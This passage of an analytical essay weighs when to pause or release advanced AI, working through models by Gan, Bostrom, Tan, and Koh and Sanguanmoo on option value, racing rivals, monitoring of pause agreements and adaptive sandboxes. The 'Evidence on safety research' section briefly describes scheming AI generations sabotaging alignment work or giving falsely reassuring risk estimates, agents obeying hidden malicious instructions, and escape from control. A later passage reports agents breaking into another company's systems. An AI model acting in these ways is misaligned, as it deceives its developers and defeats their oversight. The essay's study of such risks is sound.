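The productivity of safety research matters much more, and Gan had to infer it. The AI Futures Project judged that independent assessors able to cap each company's risk could help to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to around 40 per cent without letting China overtake the United States. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce it, a month of safety research at its usual 5 per cent share of computing power must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the group had guessed 60 per cent instead of 40, the same method would give an estimate of productivity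 less than half as high, and no policy could meet the ceiling in time.

The table applies Gan's formula to a one-year delay at different levels of productivity.

| Productivity compared with Gan's scenario | Later hazard removed, with safety research at its usual share | Later hazard removed, with all computing power in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 64 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Half | 40 per cent | 76 per cent |
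| A quarter | 23 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Zero | None | None |

These figures assume that what researchers learn from today's models still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful, the learn-first policy would work only if research were more productive than the scenario assumes.

### Evidence on safety research

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, as Gan acknowledges. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this directly, since the catastrophe has never happened.

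A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed that a well-run one-year pause would reduce the risk from around 40 to 20 per cent, and called these "very low confidence numbers". That would remove 56 per cent of the hazard, close to the 63 per cent implied by the AI Futures Project's guess. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because people who read the same arguments tend to make similar guesses.

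The evidence is better that safety work improves behaviour researchers can test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, finds that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. This suggests that work on safety has some effect beyond what better models bring. But the review covers failures such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and an agent that learns to ignore those instructions may be no less likely to escape human control. The review also found that several of the field's most-cited tests needed substantial correction after independent checks.

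Research has to keep pace with the models as well as make progress. In an earlier essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had given researchers a real chance of understanding what happens inside AI models, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. This is one company leader's judgment, but it supports the case for a delay, since the research seems able to succeed and may not do so in time.

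AI systems might make the research much faster by doing it themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next one and estimate the chance that it is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The plan requires that the first generation isn't scheming. A scheming generation might sabotage the research or produce a falsely reassuring estimate, and people might then release a dangerous system with more confidence than before. Gan's model leaves out this risk because it assumes that safety research has no effect at worst.

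Researchers also disagree about when a pause would be most productive. Bostrom makes the plausible assumption that safety work will progress moderately until the critical system exists, very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers can study it, and more slowly after that. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause is most effective at the beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Starting about nine months in is better only if stronger models make the research three times as productive and half of any early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, the risk is only slightly lower with the later pause, at 27 per cent rather than 30.

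### Delay without useful research

In the running example, a delay that produces neither knowledge nor repairs costs the company the immediate benefit and gains it nothing.

Gan shows that a delay can also make a catastrophe more likely. One proposal would slow the development of stronger models by requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. If the safety research is useless, a version of this rule that delays the final model by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company takes the same development steps but spends longer with each intermediate model.

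Another proposal would let companies use only older AI models for research. If safety research is useless, Gan's version adds 16.8 points. It slows companies most towards the end, when the models they are running are most dangerous.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late. It thinks each extra month is worth more then, because the most capable models can help with alignment. But waiting is also riskier at that stage, so a late slowdown is likely to help most if safety research works and do the most harm if it doesn't. A regulator who doesn't know how productive the research is has a stronger case for slowing down early, when waiting is relatively safe.

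In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after about month 13. It also depends on the assumption that taking a step twice as fast is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. If a sudden burst of progress is harder to control, the unused computing power could make the end of the pause more dangerous than not pausing.

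## What a delay gives up

In the running example, a company that waits and finds its system safe collects the whole later gain of 100. A real delay may lose some share f of that gain. Waiting is then worth 80(1 − f), while releasing now is worth 50, so waiting is better only if f is below 0.375. A company that would lose half the later gain by waiting should release the system at once, even if the delay would certainly reveal whether it is safe.

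In general, waiting is better when

(1 − p)H − B > f × pG

The left side is the 30 that the company gains by waiting if the delay does not reduce the later gain. The right side is how much of the later gain it can expect to lose by waiting. G had no effect on the choice in the basic model, but here it matters a great deal. If G were 10,000 instead of 100, waiting would be worthwhile only if it reduced the later gain by less than 0.375 per cent.

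Quasi-option value doesn't include this loss. When f is 0.375, waiting is worth 50 with learning and 10 without it. Quasi-option value is therefore still 40, but simple option value has fallen from 40 to 10.

The loss also means that research must catch more unsafe systems to justify a delay. If research catches a share w of unsafe systems and the delay loses a share f of the later gain, waiting is better when w is above 0.25 + 2f. When a delay loses a tenth of the later gain, the threshold rises from 25 to 45 per cent of unsafe systems.

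### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

Suppose an AI system would save a railway money every year. If the railway gets it a year late and later savings are unchanged, the railway loses one year's savings. B in the running example already includes that loss, so f is zero.

If the whole series of benefits starts later, f is positive even though every benefit eventually arrives, because people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a delay of about 16 years reduces the gain by 37.5 per cent.

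Other benefits have a deadline, because a late cure can't help someone who has already died. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, though a delay loses only the lives that the delayed system would have saved. That may be very few for a slightly better chatbot and a great many for a system that could cure most diseases. The years of trials that new treatments need make little difference, because if a cure would arrive ten years after the system, delaying the system by a year still delays the cure by a year.

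The loss from delay also depends on whether people can get the same benefit another way. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that such treatments would cut the risk of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for safer AI, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

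Waiting longer also prolongs exposure to dangers that a safe superintelligence could reduce, such as pandemics and war. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to make the world, if anything, more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. They might also speed up medical progress, but he doubts this would lower death rates quickly.

Finally, a delay can close off an opportunity forever. Bostrom worries that a pause meant to be short could become permanent. People might keep putting off the launch, or whoever is in charge at the time might always be fairly young and healthy, and so have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks a permanent pause is least likely if a leading developer pauses alone, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and most likely under a strictly enforced worldwide ban. In the running example, a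 20 per cent chance that the delay never ends reduces the value of waiting from 80 to 64, the same as if the company were certain to lose a fifth of the later gain.

Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and learn little, they may also be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with advanced heart disease, where the disease stands for ageing and ordinary illness. The patient may die on the operating table. Without the operation they might live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. They can wait for a better surgeon, but the disease may kill them first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI development sometimes use.

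Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's today. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy when

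(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, people should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If those lives were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing the 1,400 years, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the limit would be about 77 per cent. In this model, a small chance of a very long life therefore justifies a very large risk.

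The 97 per cent figure is also no guide to timing, because it comes from comparing now with never. The net present value test has the same weakness. A patient with a 10 per cent chance of surviving surgery today might prefer it to no surgery, but still do much better by waiting a year for a surgeon who could save half of such patients.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Everyone has a constant risk of dying in the meantime, m₀, of 2.5 per cent a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, 0.07 per cent a year. Safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate s (written r in the paper), so s is about 0.105 if researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. To maximise the average life expectancy of people now alive, they should launch when the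 risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

This is nearly the same as Binder's condition, with ordinary deaths as the background hazard.

The table gives this threshold and a selection of Bostrom's best delays for different launch risks today.

| Risk removed by safety work each year | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if the risk is 5% today | If 20% | If 50% | If 80% | If 95% |
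|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

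(The paper prints 14.3 years in place of the 31, apparently repeating the figure for 80 per cent. Its formula gives 31.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If researchers remove only 1 per cent of the risk a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so people should launch even at a risk of 69 per cent. If researchers remove 90 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 1 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that takes less than two years. The longest delays are justified at intermediate rates, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to lower the risk sufficiently.

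Bostrom then changes how the model values people's lives. If the risk is 50 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay in the basic model is 9.4 years. If people discount future years of life at 3 per cent, the delay rises to 11.3 years, because the centuries they hope to gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. If, in addition, people value each extra year a little less than the one before, it rises to 8.4 years. These effects are modest, but discounting matters much more when safety progress is slow. With 1 per cent progress a year and the same 50 per cent risk, it changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

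A more important problem is the assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, or roughly 0.75 per cent. That is less than a third of the 2.5 per cent in the model. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late in that period, so a short delay leads to far fewer deaths than the model implies.

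The threshold depends on how many people now alive die each year, so the correction has a large effect. With a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent safety progress, the delay rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less because the people now alive will get older. Even someone who cares only about existing people therefore has reason to wait much longer than the table suggests.

Some people have far more to lose from a delay than others. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year should want the launch as soon as the risk is below 48 per cent. Someone with a 0.5 per cent chance of dying should want to wait until the risk is below 4 per cent. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner. He rejects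 the view that a life of about 70 years is already full, because that view may reflect the poor health of old age rather than the value of living longer.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety progress is constant and instead assumes that safety work is most productive just after the critical system exists. In one scenario, superintelligence becomes possible in five years, and until then researchers remove 5 per cent of the risk each year. Once they have the system to study, they remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that.

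If nobody can change the five years, the best pause before launch is about four months when today's risk is 5 per cent, nine months when it is 20 per cent, 1.3 years when it is 50 per cent and 2.2 years when it is 80 per cent. After the productive period, the lives lost by waiting soon outweigh the extra safety.

Bostrom then lets people shorten the five years too. At a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best choice in the model is to build superintelligence immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, because researchers learn faster with the system than without it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says it doesn't amount to support for any particular policy, partly because an attempted pause could backfire.

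Pausing to use the most productive period of research makes sense in almost any version of the model, but the case for rushing to reach that period is much weaker, because rushing gives up five years of slower safety work. In the scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, the chance of catastrophe at launch would be about 26 per cent on the fast schedule and 20 per cent on the slower one.

With Bostrom's death rate, an average person has a 72 per cent chance of living to see the launch and surviving it on the fast schedule, and a 68 per cent chance on the slow one. With the actual death rate, the chances are 73 and 76 per cent, so the slow schedule is safer for people alive today. The fast schedule can still be better if people discount the future at 3 per cent, as this version of the model assumes, but then the main reason for speed is impatience rather than the number of people who would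 die waiting.

### Whose losses count

These calculations count only people alive now, which Bostrom calls a *person-affecting* perspective. An *impersonal* perspective also counts everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom explicitly sets the impersonal perspective aside, but the answer depends largely on which perspective one takes.

In his model, a year's delay loses about 2.5 per cent of the later gain, because that share of the people who could have enjoyed it has died. If future generations count equally, the people who die during the delay are a tiny fraction of everyone who could ever benefit. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

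The table shows the effect when the launch risk is 20 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. The last row leaves out individual deaths and assumes a 0.1 per cent chance each year that other dangers end humanity.

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly hazard | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, at the model's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
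| Existing people, at today's actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| The whole human future | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

Bostrom had earlier argued for great patience on impersonal grounds. He now summarises his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, and each year of delay removes one year from that total. Raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent would then be worth a delay of about 12 million years. This argument is as sensitive to its assumptions as the later one. It depends on a future of that size being possible and on people valuing lives that may never begin as much as lives already under way.

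In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom was dismayed that Bostrom, a leading thinker on extinction risk, mostly favoured rushing. He calls the passage that limits the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown advice that others may follow. He also objects that Bostrom's paper measures how long and how well people live, and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care what happens after their death. Haggstrom suspects that most would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

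Another critic, in the forum discussion of the paper, applied the same reasoning to people a thousand years ago. If they had known of a ritual with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 4 per cent chance of giving them all 1,400 years of life, performing it would have raised their average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's simplest comparison would therefore have favoured the ritual, even though it would almost certainly have left nobody alive today.

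Bostrom replied to critics there that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible, mixed view, so it is useful to work out what it implies. He doesn't claim that it is correct or endorse it overall. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a longer wait, but noted that concern for one's parents favours a shorter one. He also agreed that accounting for a wish for the world not to end would need the impersonal analysis he had left for later.

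This is a fair defence of the method, since philosophers often examine one value at a time, but it is a weaker defence of the conclusions, because even a little concern for future generations changes them a great deal. If the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 per cent. If existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 per cent. On the paper's assumptions, they would still expect to live for more than 800 years.

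Haggstrom's other main objection is that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, but the developers of a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter on the forum made a similar point about the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that it can still help to analyse the trade-offs for a patient who makes the final decision, and that in practice the process that decides the timing of superintelligence probably won't be the most legitimate one.

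## Delay when a rival can act first

The government in the first example could wait because nobody else could build its dam. A company or country that holds back an AI system doesn't have that protection. If a rival releases a similar system during the delay, the company or country may still learn whether such systems are safe, but too late to change anything.

Suppose that, while the company in the running example waits, there is a chance q that a rival releases its own version. Whoever releases first gets all the gains, and the company counts the harm in full whoever causes it. Waiting is then worth

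80(1 − q) − 40q = 80 − 120q

Quasi-option value falls from 40 to 40(1 − q), because learning helps only if the company still has a choice to make. Releasing now is still worth 50, so the company should wait only if q is below 0.25.

Waiting is worth more if the gains count whichever company gets them. If the rival goes first, it takes the same gamble the company would have taken by releasing now, which is worth 50. Waiting is therefore worth 80 − 30q, which is more than 50 unless the rival is certain to act. If q is a half, the company does better by releasing (50 against 20), but everyone taken together does better if it waits (65 against 50).

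The rival is also weighing whether to wait. In a *preemption game*, either player can act at any time and the first to act gains an advantage. If one plans to act in June, the other does better by acting in May, and the same reasoning moves the date earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. Enough uncertainty can still lead both rivals to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a 2002 model by Weeds, who compared such rivals to marathon runners pacing one another and putting off the sprint. Tan asks what happens when a disaster caused by the winner would also harm the loser.

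### The suicide region

In Tan's model, two risk-neutral states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The value of the system, V, rises and falls at random. The chance that it is safe grows with the time t that researchers have worked on safety:

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

λ is the rate at which states learn. A state that deploys with no safety research is almost certain to cause a disaster, and each further year of research helps less than the one before.

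The first state to deploy pays a cost I that it can't recover. If the system is safe, the other state gets a share c of its value and the first state keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both suffer the harm H in full. (Tan writes π for p, D for H and S for c.)

Leading is worth (1 − c)pV − (1 − p)H − I

Following is worth cpV − (1 − p)H

Each state wants to deploy as soon as leading is better than following. The term (1 − p)H is in both lines and cancels, which leaves

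V > I / ((1 − 2c)p)

A state with no rival would deploy only if leading were worth more than zero:

V > (I + (1 − p)H) / ((1 − c)p)

Tan calls the values of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose the cost is 10, the harm is 200, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the winner takes everything. The thresholds are then 12.5 and 62.5. If the system is worth 50, a state that deploys it expects to lose 10, and a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 40. So each tries to go first, although each expects to lose by it. (The condition Tan prints for the region to exist doesn't follow from his thresholds. If the winner takes everything, any harm above zero is enough.)

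If the harm doubles to 400, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 112.5. A worse disaster therefore deters neither state and widens the range in which they deploy at a loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike survives, so the harm counts only against striking. A planner responsible for both states would count the harm once for each state, so with the harm at 200, the planner would wait until the system was worth 112.5.

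The race gets faster if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own chance of being safe at 80 per cent and its rival's at 60, and a disaster would do harm of 200. Going first is then worth an extra 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the state would deploy even a system worth nothing. This "saviour premium" grows with the harm, so the people most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

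### What the result depends on

V moves at random, but neither threshold depends on how much it moves. Tan compares leading with following at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to later research. He never calculates what the two states would get if both waited, so he does not make the comparison that matters for a pause.

Suppose that two companies in the running example each have the system. They split the gains if they make the same choice, and they learn the truth if both wait. If only one releases, it takes all the gains. Each company would bear the full loss from a disaster, and two releases are no more dangerous than one. The table shows one company's expected payoff.

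| | H = 200, rival waits | H = 200, rival releases | H = 400, rival waits | H = 400, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 40 | −40 | 40 | −80 |
| Company releases | 50 | 5 | 10 | −35 |

With the harm at 200, the companies face a *prisoner's dilemma*: each does better by releasing whether or not the other does, so both release and get 5 each instead of the 40 each would get if both waited. With the harm at 400, each does best by doing the same as the other. If they trust each other to wait, both wait and get 40 each, but if they don't, both release and each expects to lose 35.

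Tan's cancellation appears in the two columns where the rival releases. In both, releasing as well is better by 45, however large the harm. But once the harm is above 250, a company that can count on its rival to wait should wait too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same pattern in a game between two countries. When the perceived risk is greater than the advantage of being first, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Tan replies that he is studying a race already under way, in which each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. That assumption may be realistic, but it is the one a treaty would be meant to change.

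The cancellation also requires that holding back does not reduce the danger, which is plausible if both systems would share the same flaw. But if a second release raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 35 per cent, then with the harm at 400 it would add 60 to the expected harm and bring at most 45 in gains. The company should then wait even if its rival had already released its system.

Tan's own remedies change what the players stand to win or lose. One is to share the system's value with the loser. In his model with a harm of 200, the race stops being premature if the loser gets 44 per cent. Another is to make states deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice the harm to each state. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. He also considers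 monitoring. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time, but a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

### How long two rivals can pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country to the model behind his risk ceiling and development deadline. The follower starts six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, Gan's term for absorbing the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

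It takes this long because there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research covers a fixed distance a each month, and copying closes a share δ of whatever gap is left, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ

In this simplified version, the follower closes about 17 per cent of the gap in the first month, and four-fifths of that progress comes from copying. Near the end, the follower has only its own slower research to rely on.

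A leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken. Gan estimates that halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months. But some rules that apply to only one country backfire. If the follower is racing, capping the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up just when the models are most dangerous.

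If both countries pause for a year and keep doing safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 per cent. A three-year pause lowers it to 2.3 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second country also finishes its programme, the chance is still 79 per cent after a two-year pause.

Countries in a joint pause may also be tempted to cheat. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while research stops. The later a country secretly resumed research, the more computing power it would have and the less time it would need to close the same gap. Inspectors would have less time to catch it, so the countries would have to pay for more monitoring.

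In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, since a country that cheats then expects 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from the agreement compared with racing.

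| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The next table shows how that date changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

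| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower gets 41 per cent of its initial progress by copying | 2.5 |
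| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Gan's dates deserve little weight, since he says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Deterrence is also weak protection here, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. But in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still finishes first, so the follower would gain nothing by cheating if only finishing first mattered.

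The direction of the result is more robust. As long as computing power grows during a pause, each side has less time to respond to cheating, even though the visible gap between them stays the same. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power would slow this loss of response time. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes as a five-year pause starting in 2035, would probably need such a limit.

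### Visible danger

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear of losing control can make pausing in each country's own interest. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each country weighs the cost of losing control against the advantage of winning. If the cost seems high enough, both countries pause even without trusting each other. If it seems low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may need trust to pause, or the leader may pause while the follower gambles on overtaking it.

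Decisions depend on how dangerous AI seems, so Roussel and colleagues expect agreement to become easier as the dangers become more obvious. They point to expert warnings and to polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Tan predicts that even a serious accident will do little by itself, because the reward for winning stays the same. If each side thinks its own systems are safer, an accident could speed up the race.

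The table of payoffs supports part of each view. Raising the harm from 200 to 400 makes a joint pause stable, but it doesn't give either company a reason to stop first. In Gan's model, with the risks from his own scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart if its rival cheats. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible until safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

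Governments and companies responded to visible danger in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training and later shelved a model. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company waited for its rivals to agree, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which every player assumes that the others will continue. But the delays were short, and OpenAI had released a successor to the shelved model by November.

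In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the White House's account). The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also provide for a channel to report AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this.

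None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In Gan's model, such restrictions lengthen the follower's catch-up time, which gives the leader more room to pause. The restrictions could also convince China that the United States intends to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

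The incident channel would help after an accident but wouldn't reveal a secret programme, so it can't replace inspections. The most useful part of the dialogue may be the exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, which needs no inspectors. Bessent expects the two countries to make this exchange, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Gan simulated a case in which the leader pauses alone for as long as it can and the follower then carries on to the end. The chance of catastrophe was 94 per cent if the follower relied on its own safety research, and 47 per cent if it also adopted half of the leader's progress on safety.

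## Staged release and adjustable limits

The two companies in the last section could only release a system or hold it back. Real companies have choices in between. They can try a system out on a few people, or offer it as a hosted model before publishing its weights. That way they learn something while committing to little.

### What a trial has to reveal

Suppose the company in the running example can run a closed trial at a cost of 2. The trial does no lasting harm. If the system is unsafe, there is a chance t that the company discovers this before the trial ends. If it finds nothing wrong, it releases the system to everyone. The trial is then worth

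80 − 40(1 − t) − 2 = 38 + 40t

Releasing at once is worth 50, so the trial is better if t, the chance that it reveals the danger, is above 0.3. Waiting without a trial is worth 40 + 40w, where w is the chance that research alone would reveal the danger in the same time. The trial is better than waiting if it raises the chance of discovery by more than five percentage points.

If a danger appears only at scale, t is hardly higher than w, and the company would do better to save the 2. It could enlarge the trial in stages, but it would learn most from the stages that carry most of the risk.

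A trial also fails if nobody can undo it. If a developer gives a model's weights to only 100 trusted partners, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

Some dangers might do all their harm during the trial, before anyone can react. Let s be the chance that an unsafe system does this. Even a trial that would otherwise always reveal the danger is then worth only 78 − 40s. At s = 0.5, the trial is worth 58, and waiting is better if research alone would catch more than 45 per cent of unsafe systems. This may be the right way to think about losing control of an AI system, since a system able to escape would need only one opportunity.

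### A limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators have long used trials of growing size. In the United States, a drug company tests a new medicine on more people in each phase, and the Food and Drug Administration can halt the trials between phases. Financial regulators have taken a similar approach since 2016, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a *regulatory sandbox*, in which firms test new products for a limited time under lighter rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reports the OECD's view that sandboxes work best when the rules are uncertain and live tests can teach regulators things that consultations can't.

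Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, work out what form such limits should take. In their model, a firm develops a technology in irreversible steps. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. The firm and its regulator both learn as development goes on, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm also cares less about harm than the regulator does, perhaps because other people bear most of the damage or because it is racing a rival.

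They recommend an *adaptive sandbox*. The firm pays no extra tax on further steps until it reaches a hard limit, which it cannot pass, regardless of its beliefs. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and moves the limit as that information changes.

For example, suppose that each step brings 10 if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, the first step does damage of 10, the second 20, the third 30 and so on. The regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is beneficial, and doesn't expect to learn more soon. On average, the fourth step brings 8 and does damage of 8, so the regulator sets the limit at four steps. If new evidence raised its estimate to 90 per cent, it would move the limit to nine. A firm with the same 80 per cent estimate that bears only a fifth of the damage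 would take 20 steps.

Within the limit, the regulator does not intervene because the firm's decisions reveal what it has learned. A firm that stops early must have learned something bad, and a regulator who cares more about harm would have wanted to stop too. A subsidy would weaken this effect by paying the firm to continue after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review of financial sandboxes that found regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the products they had chosen.

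The regulator also has no reason to abandon the arrangement halfway. If the firm stops early, easier terms would only encourage it to do something the regulator would regret. If the firm reaches the limit and wants to go on, the regulator can't tell how good its reasons are.

### Growing confidence without a disaster

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*. At each step the firm either discovers that the technology is harmful and stops, or discovers nothing and becomes a little more confident that it is safe. This is reasonable, since a step without bad news is evidence of safety. But the firm's confidence may grow just fast enough to make the next step worthwhile for the firm, when anyone who counted all the damage would stop. If the technology is harmful, the firm will have grown steadily more confident that it is safe.

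In the example, the firm needs to be 90 per cent confident to take its 45th step, while society would want it to be 98 per cent confident. If weak optimism is enough to keep the firm going, it has a 44 per cent chance of reaching that step even when the technology is harmful. Society loses 32 on average with every step after the 20th, and the losses never level off. Society would be better off if the firm learned nothing, because it would then stop at the 20th step.

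A tax that corrects the firm's incentives at its starting level of confidence leaves a gap at every higher level. Suppose the regulator charges 6.4 for each step, which is just enough to stop the firm after four steps at 80 per cent confidence. The firm would then take its tenth step at 88 per cent confidence, while society would want it to wait for 91 per cent. The table shows society's average result under weak optimism.

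| Policy | If 10 steps are possible | If 20 are possible | If 40 are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −30 | −260 | −900 |
| Tax of 6.4 a step | 0 | −39 | −138 |
| Limit of four steps | 12 | 12 | 12 |

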